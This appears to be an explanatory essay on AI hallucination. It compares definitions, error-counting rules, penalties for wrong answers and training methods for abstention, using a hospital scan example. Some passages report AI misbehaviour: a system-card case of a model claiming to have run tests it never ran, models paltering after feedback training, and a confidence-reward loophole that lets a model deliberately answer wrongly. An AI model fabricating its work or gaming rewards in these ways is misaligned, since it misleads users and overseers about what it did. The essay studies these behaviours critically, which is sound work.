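Suppose the hospital's assistant also summarizes a referral letter for a patient. The letter says she had surgery in 2019, a typing error for 2016, and lists warfarin among her medicines without explaining what it is. The assistant repeats the wrong year and adds, correctly, that warfarin is a blood thinner. The table shows how each definition classifies these two statements and two guesses about the missing scan.

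| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the input | "You take warfarin" | "You had surgery in 2019" |
| Not supported by the input | "Warfarin is a blood thinner"; "The scan is normal", when it is | "The scan is normal", when it shows a tumor |

The bottom-left cell contains two very different statements. The assistant has excellent grounds for its statement about warfarin, but they come from its training rather than the letter. Its statement about the scan is a lucky guess based only on the 70% base rate. If "supported" meant supported by everything the assistant has to go on, only the statement about warfarin would move to the top row.

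The next table shows which statements are hallucinations under each definition.

| Definition | Unlucky guess about the scan | Lucky guess about the scan | Wrong year copied from the letter | Correct addition about warfarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plausible but false statement (OpenAI) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A statement the source doesn't support (summarization) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A claim that is false in the reference world (Liu and colleagues), if that is the real world | Yes | No | Yes | No |
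| The same, if it is the input and omitted facts are unknown | No | No | No | No |
| An answer without enough knowledge to support it (Li and Du's confabulation) | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Only the last definition distinguishes a lucky guess from sound use of background knowledge. It is also the closest to evidentialism, because Feldman and Conee's principle covers all the evidence a person has.

Willison discusses answers that correctly summarized misinformation found online and says they were not hallucinations. Similarly, an assistant that copies a wrong surgery date from a letter misinforms the patient but invents nothing. The remedy is to correct the letter or compare it with another record. The assistant could also have written "According to the letter, you had surgery in 2019", which is both supported and true.

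### Is an invented image a different kind of error?

Asadi and colleagues argue that mirages are not hallucinations. In their account, a hallucinating model fills in ungrounded details "within a valid epistemic frame". It is right about its task and what it has received, but it makes up a citation for an essay or describes an object that isn't in a photograph. In a mirage, the frame itself is false, because the model acts as if it had received an image and bases the rest of the conversation on it. They add that, unlike the hallucinations researchers usually study, a mirage can produce a response that is "correct in every sense".

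Suppose a scan fails to upload, the assistant describes clear lungs anyway, and the scan on the doctor's computer does show clear lungs. The description is accurate, so if hallucinations are false statements about the patient, Asadi and colleagues are right that we need another word for it.

Under the definition from summarization, though, the description is clearly an extrinsic hallucination, because nothing in the input supports any of it. Anthropic also uses the word for such cases. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 distinguishes "factual hallucinations", which are errors about the world, from "situational hallucinations", which are errors about the model's own situation, such as responding to an attachment that nobody provided. Anthropic treats factual hallucinations as a problem of knowing how much one knows, and situational ones as a problem of self-awareness.

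"Correct in every sense" is also too strong. Even when the lungs are clear, "This image shows clear lungs" falsely implies that the model has an image. Liu and colleagues treat a similar case as a hallucination. An AI agent tries to click a "Submit" button on a web page that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", and they count the implied claim that a Submit button exists as false. If we count implied claims about the input in the same way, every mirage contains a falsehood.

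The distinction between a false frame and a false detail is not sharp either. A made-up citation implies that a claim has a source, much as a mirage implies that a description is based on an image. The models that named objects in completely black videos had received a real file with a real soundtrack, so the frame was partly valid.

The distinction is still useful in practice, because mirages and invented details call for different checks. Comparing an answer with the facts won't expose a mirage that happens to be right. Reading the model's reasoning won't help much either, since Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between descriptions of absent images and descriptions of real ones. Checking that the file arrived catches every mirage about a missing file, but someone has to look up a citation to find out whether it was invented. It therefore makes sense to keep the name "mirage"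 but classify mirages as a distinct type of hallucination.

### Confabulation

"Hallucination" suggests that a model perceives something that isn't there. Critics have proposed several replacements, and each implies something different about what happens inside the model.

Some patients with memory disorders fill gaps with invented memories that they sincerely believe, which doctors call confabulation. Beren Millidge proposed the word for language models in 2023. It fits the way a model supplies a missing fact that suits the context, but it also implies that the model is unaware of doing so. Liu and colleagues think "hallucination" is too well established to replace.

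Li and Du's version implies less about the model's state, and anyone can test for it by asking the same question several times and comparing the meanings of the answers. Gemini 3 Pro's varied diagnoses of the same absent image would fail this test, but an assistant that said "normal" after every failed upload would pass with no more evidence about the patients. A model that has learned a common misconception would also pass, because it would repeat the mistake.

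### Bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave "bullshit" a technical meaning in his essay *On Bullshit*. Unlike a liar, who misrepresents the facts or what he believes about them, a bullshitter misrepresents what he is doing. He appears to be trying to describe how things are, but he doesn't care whether what he says is true. Bullshit can therefore be true, so the term fits a lucky guess about a missing scan well.

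Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, apply Frankfurt's idea of bullshit to language models. They say ChatGPT's false statements are neither "lying", which means deliberately saying something false, nor "hallucinating", which they take to mean blamelessly saying something false because of misleading input. They argue that ChatGPT can't be concerned with truth, and that its designers built it to produce text that appears concerned with truth. They call any speech produced without regard for truth "soft" bullshit. "Hard" bullshit also requires an attempt to deceive the audience about the speaker's agenda.

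A mirage resembles hard bullshit because it is presented as a report of something the model has seen. But hard bullshit requires an intention to deceive, and whether chatbots have intentions is disputed. Soft bullshit requires only a lack of regard for truth, but that definition also fits a thermometer's readings, which nobody would call bullshit. The label is more convincing if something has pushed the system away from the truth.

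*The Polite Liar* (2025) blames training from human feedback, in which developers reward replies that people rate highly. It argues that raters respond to fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which measures truth. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some experimental support. It introduces a "Bullshit Index", which measures a model's indifference to truth, and reports higher indifference after training from human feedback. This training also made models palter more, which means misleading people with true statements. A definition of hallucination based on truth would miss every case of paltering.

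*The Polite Liar* goes too far in suggesting that truth has no influence on training. Raters can notice some errors, and developers also reward accuracy directly. Anthropic says it trains Claude to answer when it is confident it knows the answer and to decline otherwise. A model trained this way may fail to track the truth, but it is hardly indifferent to it by design. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* questions more generally whether Frankfurt's concept of bullshit applies to language models.

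### Shameless guesses

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks "hallucination" misleads people into believing that AI errors are crazy or incomprehensible. In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, he compares these errors to a student's guesses in an exam. Most students guess on a multiple-choice question when they don't know the answer. Few would write "John Smith" whenever a history question asked for a name, though it would occasionally be right. Fewer still would make up an essay about how Thomas Edison invented the cotton gin and cite a fake source, because the tiny chance of a better grade isn't worth the embarrassment. According to Alexander, models have no such shame, and their training rewards right guesses without punishing wrong ones. He thinks the interesting question is why models sometimes don't hallucinate, and he credits post-training.

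This is a loose description of pre-training, which does penalize a model for giving a low probability to the word that comes next. The description also makes the model's state sound more settled than it is. Alexander planned to call the post "Lies, Not Hallucinations", because researchers had found internal activity related to deception while models were making things up, but friends talked him out of it. The model in his example is giving its real best guess, "John Smith", whereas a liar hides a better answer.

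An example in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 supports part of Alexander's view. An early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and produced two candidate strategies. It had no way to run code, but it reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". Anthropic examined those words with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into English. The output described a model that "never actually ran it in the session" and was inventing the experiment.

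If that translation is accurate, "confabulation" and "best guess" are both wrong for this case, and "lie" is closer. The model might have been guessing about which strategy was better, but not about whether it had run a test. This is a single example, though, from transcripts mostly chosen because monitoring had flagged them as concerning, and the tool's translations may contain errors.

Gemini's bias toward disease when no image is provided suggests that mirages don't fit "best guess" very well either. Alexander's phrase also relies on the word "shameless" to convey that the guess isn't labeled as one, which is what matters most to a doctor waiting for a scan result.

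No single word is likely to describe every case, because models can produce the same sentence in different internal states. If a model writes "The scan shows no abnormality" when no scan was attached, a doctor reading the sentence can't tell whether the model failed to notice that the scan was missing or noticed and answered anyway. We can still establish that the sentence lacked support without knowing which happened.

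### What each way of counting rewards

Suppose the assistant says "The scan is normal" after each of 1,000 failed uploads, and 70% of the scans are in fact normal. If only false statements count as hallucinations, there are 300, a rate of 30%. The same behavior would give a rate of 60% in an emergency department where 40% of scans are normal, and 5% in a screening clinic where 95% are normal. The assistant has no evidence about any of the patients, so this rate partly measures how healthy they are. If every unsupported statement counts as a hallucination, there are 1,000 in all three places.

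OpenAI used a truth-based count when it compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. It treated the share of wrong answers as the hallucination rate.

| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

The older o4-mini was slightly more accurate but gave almost three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI says strategic guessing raises accuracy while producing more errors. Some of o4-mini's right answers may therefore have been lucky guesses, which neither the accuracy nor the error rate penalizes. The newer model's error rate is lower largely because it answered fewer questions. When it did answer, it was wrong 54% of the time, compared with 76% for o4-mini.

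A test that counts only the source as support can label true statements as hallucinations. If an assistant explained in 1,000 summaries that warfarin is a blood thinner, and the sources didn't say so, this strict test would record 1,000 hallucinations, although the explanation is true. A developer who trained the model to lower that number would remove a useful explanation. The strict test is appropriate when a reader wants to know only what a document contains, as a lawyer might with a contract.

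Counting support from all the model's evidence avoids both faults but is difficult because nobody has a list of what a model knows. Repeating the question gives a rough indication. Asadi and colleagues also suggest comparing a model's answers with and without the images. If the answers hardly change, the model isn't basing them on the images, however accurate the answers are. The comparison works only across many cases, since even a model that reads scans perfectly would say "normal" about most of them.

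Anthropic describes factual hallucinations as including confident answers to questions the model doesn't know the answer to, which would cover lucky guesses, but its test for them counts only wrong answers. To discourage guessing, Anthropic also reports the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. For prompts that refer to something missing, it instead checks whether the model invented the missing item.

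A model can improve on one kind of test and get worse on the other. Claude Mythos 5 had a higher share of correct answers than any earlier Claude model on three of four factual tests. On the missing-item prompts, it avoided inventing anything 82% of the time, down from 94% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes both results to a greater tendency to attempt an answer. But that tendency doesn't always affect both. Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, abstained even less often on factual questions, yet Anthropic found in a separate automated audit that it misrepresented its inputs significantly less than earlier models.

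## Which scoring rule makes "I don't know" the best answer?

Most popular tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, guessing never scores worse than abstaining. If wrong answers lose points, abstaining scores better on average when the chance of being right is below a threshold set by the size of the penalty. But the penalty doesn't depend on what an answer is based on, so if most scans are normal, a small penalty still rewards an assistant for saying that a scan it hasn't seen is normal.

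This section's case for penalties comes from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The paper explains why pre-training produces false statements and why later training has not eliminated them. OpenAI released the first version as a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published the final version in April 2026.

### Why pre-trained models make things up

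Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with a task that looks easier, judging whether a given statement is valid. Suppose someone mixes true statements from the training data with an equal number of random false ones, and a program has to sort them. Any language model can do this job, because it assigns a probability to every possible text. The program accepts a text as valid if the model's probability for it exceeds 1/E, where E is the number of possible false texts. Then

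error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ.

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and V is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model produces texts above the cutoff and how often those texts occur in the source of its training data.

The factor of 2 comes from the mixture. Half of the mixture is false texts, so each of the E false texts makes up 1/(2E) of it. If the program wrongly accepts a false text, the model assigns that text a probability above 1/E, which is at least twice its share of the mixture.

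Suppose the training data never mention a person's birthday, and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below the cutoff of 1/364, so the program rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half of the mixture. Here δ is zero, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

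A model that always said "I don't know" would never make an error, which is consistent with the theorem. Such a model gives all its probability to a reply that is rare in ordinary text, so δ is close to 1 and the formula does not guarantee any errors. Pre-training pushes δ toward zero, because a model with a large δ could predict its training text better just by rescaling its probabilities. The result therefore applies to models fresh from pre-training, but may not apply after post-training. The OpenAI preprint gives the example of a database of answers combined with a calculator, which would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else.

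### Facts seen only once

Another theorem estimates how many errors to expect. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, though not necessarily the ones that appeared once. This follows from a method Alan Turing devised, which uses the share of a sample that has appeared exactly once to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. When a fact is new, the model can only guess. The proof is in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Because a trained model can't depend on answers it never saw, the proof treats those answers as if they were chosen at random after training.

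The full result is

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

with a probability of at least 99%. Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that answer a question answered nowhere else in the data, and m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays). The third term matters when there are few examples. If s is 20% and δ is zero, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, while 100 million guarantee about 18%.

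The theorem assumes that the training data contain no false statements, that each answer can be written in only one way, and that users ask the same mix of questions as the training data. None of this is realistic, but Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors where these assumptions fail. They also assume that each question has one right answer, that every possible answer was equally likely to be the right one, and that other questions give no clue to it. These assumptions fit birthdays better than chest X-rays. If 70% of scans are normal, a model can do much better than chance on a scan it has never seen, and we can't use the theorem to work out how often it will be wrong.

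The theory counts "I don't know" as a valid reply, and a well-calibrated model gives it about as often as it appears in the training data. Standard image data include no cases where the image is missing, so a model trained on them has no examples of "No image arrived" to imitate.

### Why guessing beats abstaining

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring rules discourage this. Let p be the probability that the model's best answer is right. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, answering scores p on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. A random pick from five options scores 0.2 on average. After the failed X-ray upload, "The scan is normal" scores 0.7 on average, while "No image arrived" scores 0.

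Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks, or standard tests, from four leaderboards as they stood in mid-2025. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which tests software repair, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user should get 3 or 4, but a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations can get 5 or 6.

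*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four other widely used tests, including a set of school math problems called GSM8K, also give no credit for abstaining. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) makes the same criticism of tests for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. When a user leaves out a necessary detail, asking for it uses up turns and may leave the task unfinished, so under most scoring rules the agent scores at least as well by guessing. Tests can also give too much credit to an agent that does nothing. *Designing for Doubt* cites a finding by Zhu and colleagues that a program returning only empty responses scored 38% on one agent benchmark, more than GPT-4o.

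### How a penalty sets the threshold

Suppose a wrong answer costs L points. Answering then earns

p − (1 − p)L

on average, and abstaining still earns 0. Answering is better when

p > L/(1 + L).

The confidence threshold is the probability of being correct above which a model should answer. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer give thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The preprint misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2. A tester can create the same incentives by giving points for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

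Kalai and colleagues trace this approach to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, and some human exams have long used it, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

The table shows the average score for saying "The scan is normal" after a failed upload in the emergency department, the whole hospital and the screening clinic from the earlier examples. Abstaining scores 0 everywhere.

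| Penalty L | Threshold | Emergency department (40% normal) | Hospital (70% normal) | Screening clinic (95% normal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.4 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −5.0 | −2.0 | 0.5 |

At the hospital, a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer rewards the assistant for describing a scan it was never shown, while a penalty of 3 makes abstaining the better choice. At the screening clinic, guessing "normal" still scores better on average than abstaining when the penalty is 9, and abstaining becomes better only when the penalty is above 19. In the emergency department, guessing "normal" loses points on average even with a penalty of 1, but at that penalty the assistant could guess "abnormal" instead, which would be right 60% of the time and score 0.2 on average.

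### Confidence and support

The threshold depends only on how likely an answer is to be right, while evidentialists ask what supports it. Suppose one patient's scan fails to upload, and the assistant uses the hospital's records to estimate a 70% chance that it is normal. Another patient's scan, from the emergency department, is blurry but raises the probability of "normal" from 40% to 70%. "The scan is normal" has the same expected score in both cases, but only the second answer is based partly on the patient's scan.

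The assistant needs evidence to apply the threshold. It knows that "normal" will be right 70% of the time only because it has the hospital's records, and Feldman and Conee count background evidence too. They could accept a credence of 0.7 in both cases, or they could say that 70% is too little for belief in either case, which is roughly the standard that a penalty of 3 enforces. With a higher penalty, the assistant may therefore need stronger evidence to answer, but none of that evidence has to come from the scan.

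A test can make "I don't know" the best answer by changing what it counts as right. If there is no X-ray, the grader can mark every description of one as wrong, even if it matches the patient's lungs. A description then has no chance of being marked right, so any penalty for wrong answers makes abstaining the best reply.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, deleted the correct option from each of 1,118 multiple-choice math questions. Models could choose one of the remaining options or abstain, and they scored 4 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Under that rule, guessing normally raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 20%, but with the correct option removed, every guess lost a point.

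The nine models chose an invalid option 9.9–52.2% of the time, even though the prompt told them to abstain if no option was valid. GPT-5 did so in 11.6% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 20.7%. Weak math ability doesn't fully explain these errors, because the models still chose an invalid option 8.6–45.5% of the time on questions that each had consistently solved when the right option was present.

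Changing the penalty to half a point or two points made little difference to the six models that Kim and Jung tested this way. Warning the models that there might be no valid option helped much more. Gemini 3 Flash chose an invalid option on 31% of the questions it had consistently solved when it had no warning, and on 9% when it had one. A missing image should be easier to notice than a missing option, since a model has to solve the problem to find out that the answer isn't listed. However, this kind of grading depends on the tester knowing that the evidence is missing, which is easy after deleting an image but harder with a panel of market data that may contain a faint signal.

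Kalai and colleagues' rule also gives every abstention the same score, so "I don't know" scores the same as "No image arrived", although the doctor learns what to do only from the second reply. They call their division of replies into right, wrong and abstaining "deliberately simple", and would also like tests to handle replies such as "I would guess".

*AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of when agents should hold back from acting, fails an agent that takes no harmful action but never tells the user why, because the user has nothing to act on. These silent abstentions occurred in 17.8% of the runs that called for abstention. Giving them full credit would noticeably change the ranking of the 17 models and raise Kimi K2.5 by 24 percentage points on the main measure.

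### Telling the model the rule

Testers have usually penalized wrong answers without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule alongside the question, which they call an open rubric. For example, the prompt could state that right answers earn 1 point and wrong answers lose 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. If the rule is hidden, a bold model does best under a low penalty and a cautious one under a high penalty. Stating the rule lets a single model do best under any penalty by adjusting when it abstains.

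Kalai and colleagues compare o4-mini with the more cautious GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. When the prompt stated no scoring rule, o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-5-mini answered 16.0%. When the prompt told both models always to guess, o4-mini got 20.2% right and GPT-5-mini got 21.8%.

The main experiment tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. A model answered each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice, then judged whether the answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained. The table shows average scores without and with this check.

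| Model | Rule unstated, L = 0 | Rule unstated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

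The check lowers every model's score under ordinary accuracy, which has no penalty and no stated rule, so a developer who wants to top a leaderboard would leave it out. When the rule is stated, the check raises all four models' scores at every penalty, including 3 and 9.

The penalty itself explains part of this, since the check also helps at L = 1 when the rule is unstated. At L = 0, the stated rule forbids abstaining, so the gains there come from a different procedure, in which the model chose the better of its two answers. Even without the check, stating the rule raised every model's score at L = 1, most of all Grok 4's, which rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

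The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means the model gave fewer than three right answers for every wrong one.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

An open rubric works only if models can apply it, and two later studies cast doubt on whether they can. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, stated penalties from 0.1 to 100 points on three tests and found that models abstained hardly more often as the penalty rose. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer changed almost nothing.

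Wang and colleagues then asked each model how confident it was and counted its answer only if that confidence exceeded the threshold, rather than letting the model decide whether to answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. All ten models improved but still scored below zero. That wouldn't happen if their stated confidence were well calibrated, since answers would then count only when their expected score was positive.

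In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (November 2026), Moon tested 12 versions of small open models with Kalai and colleagues' wording. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have gone up or stayed the same. The models were responding to the explicit option to abstain, regardless of the penalty for a wrong answer.

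The models might have failed because they couldn't estimate their chances of being right. Moon checked this by telling them the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. Their decisions still barely followed the threshold. These models are far smaller than the ones Kalai and colleagues tested, which did respond to the stakes, so the result may not hold for leading models. It does show that a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model is following the rule.

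Confidence seems to affect when models abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that four models' stated confidence helped predict which questions they would abstain on, even after controlling for a separate, calibrated measure of their confidence. A model may therefore abstain on roughly the right questions but use its own confidence cutoff.

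Applying the threshold outside the model requires a good estimate of p. Moon adjusted the models' self-assessments to match their accuracy on one set of trivia questions, then used the adjusted self-assessments on a set about more obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, this scored worse than abstaining on every question.

### Who should set the penalty?

In their OpenAI preprint, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the right penalty depends on the situation. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for an elevator. OpenAI's own guidelines for its models only rank the outcomes, with a right answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last. Kalai and colleagues say it would be impractical to base penalties on real harms, because these vary with the problem, the application and the users. They suggest that testers state a threshold, even an arbitrary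 or random one, since a good model should be able to follow any threshold.

That is a sensible way to run a test, but it doesn't settle which threshold an assistant should use at work. Users rarely state one, as Kalai and colleagues concede. A hospital could estimate the penalty by comparing each outcome with abstaining. Suppose a doctor can resend a missing scan in one minute, so a right guess saves one minute. If a wrong guess delays treatment by an hour, the penalty is 60 times the reward, and the threshold is 60/61, or about 98%. By this standard, the assistant shouldn't guess even at the screening clinic.

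The penalty is so high partly because abstaining loses so little time. If the scan were lost for good and a right guess saved an hour instead of a minute, the same harm would give a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50%. It therefore makes little sense to use one penalty for wrong guesses on all questions. That penalty is likely to be too low for missing files, which someone can send again, or too high for questions that nobody can yet answer. It also treats all errors alike, although missing a tumor is usually worse than raising a false alarm. The hospital is better placed than the model's developer to estimate the harm and the time lost, but patients bear most of the harm when its estimates are wrong.

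### Who has adopted penalties?

The most prominent of the tests discussed here is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It asked 36 models 6,000 difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The prompt told the models to answer only if they were confident, and the scoring subtracted a point for each wrong answer. Only three models scored above zero on a scale from −100 to 100, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but when they didn't answer correctly, they gave a wrong answer 81% and 64% of the time, respectively.

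A model that always abstained would have scored zero and ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues note that no real model came close to this, since even the most cautious attempted 42% of the questions. Still, an error penalty needs a second measure, such as accuracy, to identify a model that ranks well only because it abstains.

Anthropic's count of right answers minus wrong ones uses the same penalty of 1. Both scores therefore set the threshold for answering at 50%, and would reward a model for saying that a scan it hasn't seen is normal at a hospital where 70% of scans are normal. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested much harsher rules, giving 11 leading models math, medical and science questions with stated penalties as high as 100 points.

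These are still specialized tests, which OpenAI considers insufficient on their own. It wants the main accuracy-based tests to change their scoring, because otherwise models will keep learning to guess. Tangermann's *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds* reports an objection from Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, who doubts that companies will want this change and argues that the AI industry has no economic incentive to fix hallucinations. The objection doesn't change the mathematics of the threshold, but it is relevant to who should choose the penalty. A company worried about losing users to a rival whose model answers more often could adopt an open rubric and still set the penalty low.

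## How are models trained to abstain, and how well does it work?

A better scoring rule does little for users until developers use it to change how a model behaves. They can train the model further, change its prompt, or add a separate check that withholds weak answers. Each approach can make a model abstain far more often, but usually also prevents some answers that would have been right. Most of them target answers that are likely to be wrong rather than answers that lack support.

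### What developers ask for

OpenAI describes the behavior it wants from its models in its Model Spec, a public document of rules and defaults. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the harm from mistakes such as a wrong medication dose. OpenAI also wants a model to say so explicitly when it can't carry out an instruction. By this standard, an assistant should tell the doctor that it can't read an X-ray it never received.

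OpenAI has revised the document several times since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on August 18, 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both subjects matter when an upload fails, since "What does this chest X-ray show?" presupposes that there is an X-ray. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records another update on October 29, covering human intent, oversight, memory and other topics.

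The rules also differ in how easily someone can override them. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists "Do not lie" as a user-level rule in the February 2025 version, but "Express uncertainty" as only a guideline. A user or developer has to override a user-level rule explicitly, while context alone can override a guideline. So if a hospital's software required only a one-line finding, a model might reasonably leave out its doubts.

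*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Model Spec as a framework for intended behavior. OpenAI says the framework is partly a target and does not claim that models already follow it perfectly. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) announced tests to measure the gap between intended and actual behavior. Anthropic similarly says it aims for Claude to answer only when it is confident.

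### Labeling questions "I don't know"

The most direct method is to show a model examples of abstention. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a version based on R-Tuning (Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Developers ask the model a set of questions with known answers. They keep the correct answer as the training example for each question the model gets right, and replace it with "I don't know" for each one the model gets wrong. Then they train the model on the whole set.

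The labels depend on whether an answer was right, so they can't separate knowledge from luck. A model that knew nothing would get a quarter of four-option questions right by chance, and this method would train it to keep answering them. Missing inputs make the problem worse. Suppose a developer applied the method to 1,000 failed X-ray uploads, 700 of the X-rays were normal, and the model guessed "normal" every time. The training set would have 700 examples labeled "normal" and 300 labeled "I don't know", although nothing in the inputs distinguishes the two groups.

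### Paying a model to abstain

In reinforcement learning, a model generates replies, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Jha and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a score between the two for "I don't know". If that score is r, answering scores higher on average than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2.

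They trained two small open models, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B, on questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. The table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
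| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10.3 / 41 |

With the highest reward, Qwen's error rate fell to 10.3%, from 27.3% before training and 32.5% when it had no option to abstain. Compared with the untrained model that could abstain, its share of wrong answers fell by 17.0 percentage points, but its share of right answers fell by 17.4. Whether that is an improvement depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point and abstaining earns nothing, Qwen scored about 38 per 100 questions both before and after training. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, training raised its score from about −17 to 17.

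Granite learned to abstain on every question. Its answers were right less than half the time, so always abstaining earned more than always answering. Abstaining only on the questions it would get wrong would have earned more still, but Granite didn't learn to do that. Jha and colleagues tested the models on only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance, but a jump from 7% to 100% is unlikely to be.

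The method failed in a different way on math problems without answer options. Granite had abstained on only 0.03% of them before training, which left almost no abstentions to reward. After training, it never abstained and got 66% right and 34% wrong.

To get around this, Jha and colleagues first trained Granite on examples with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". Reinforcement learning then produced a model that was right 35% of the time, wrong 26% and abstained on the rest. They point out that this halves the original model's errors. Compared with the version that never abstained, though, its share of right answers was 31 percentage points lower and its share of wrong answers only 8 points lower (the comparison is rough because the two runs used different rewards for abstaining). When they chose the "I don't know" examples by R-Tuning's method instead, the model did worse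 on these problems, with 21% right and 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues suspect that about 60% of its replies were "I don't know" by the end of the first stage, and that it never recovered.

### Paying a model for honest confidence

A model could state its confidence with each answer instead of choosing between answering and abstaining. Using the Brier score as the reward encourages honest probabilities, but a model can also get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model with this reward in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, and its accuracy fell to almost zero.

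Adding 1 point for a right answer closes the loophole. If a model has a probability p of being right and reports it honestly, the average reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p².

A deliberately wrong answer earns 0, so it always pays to try. The balance is delicate, however. If the Brier penalty counts double, the average reward becomes

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1),

which is negative when p is below 50%. The model then does better by throwing the hard questions.

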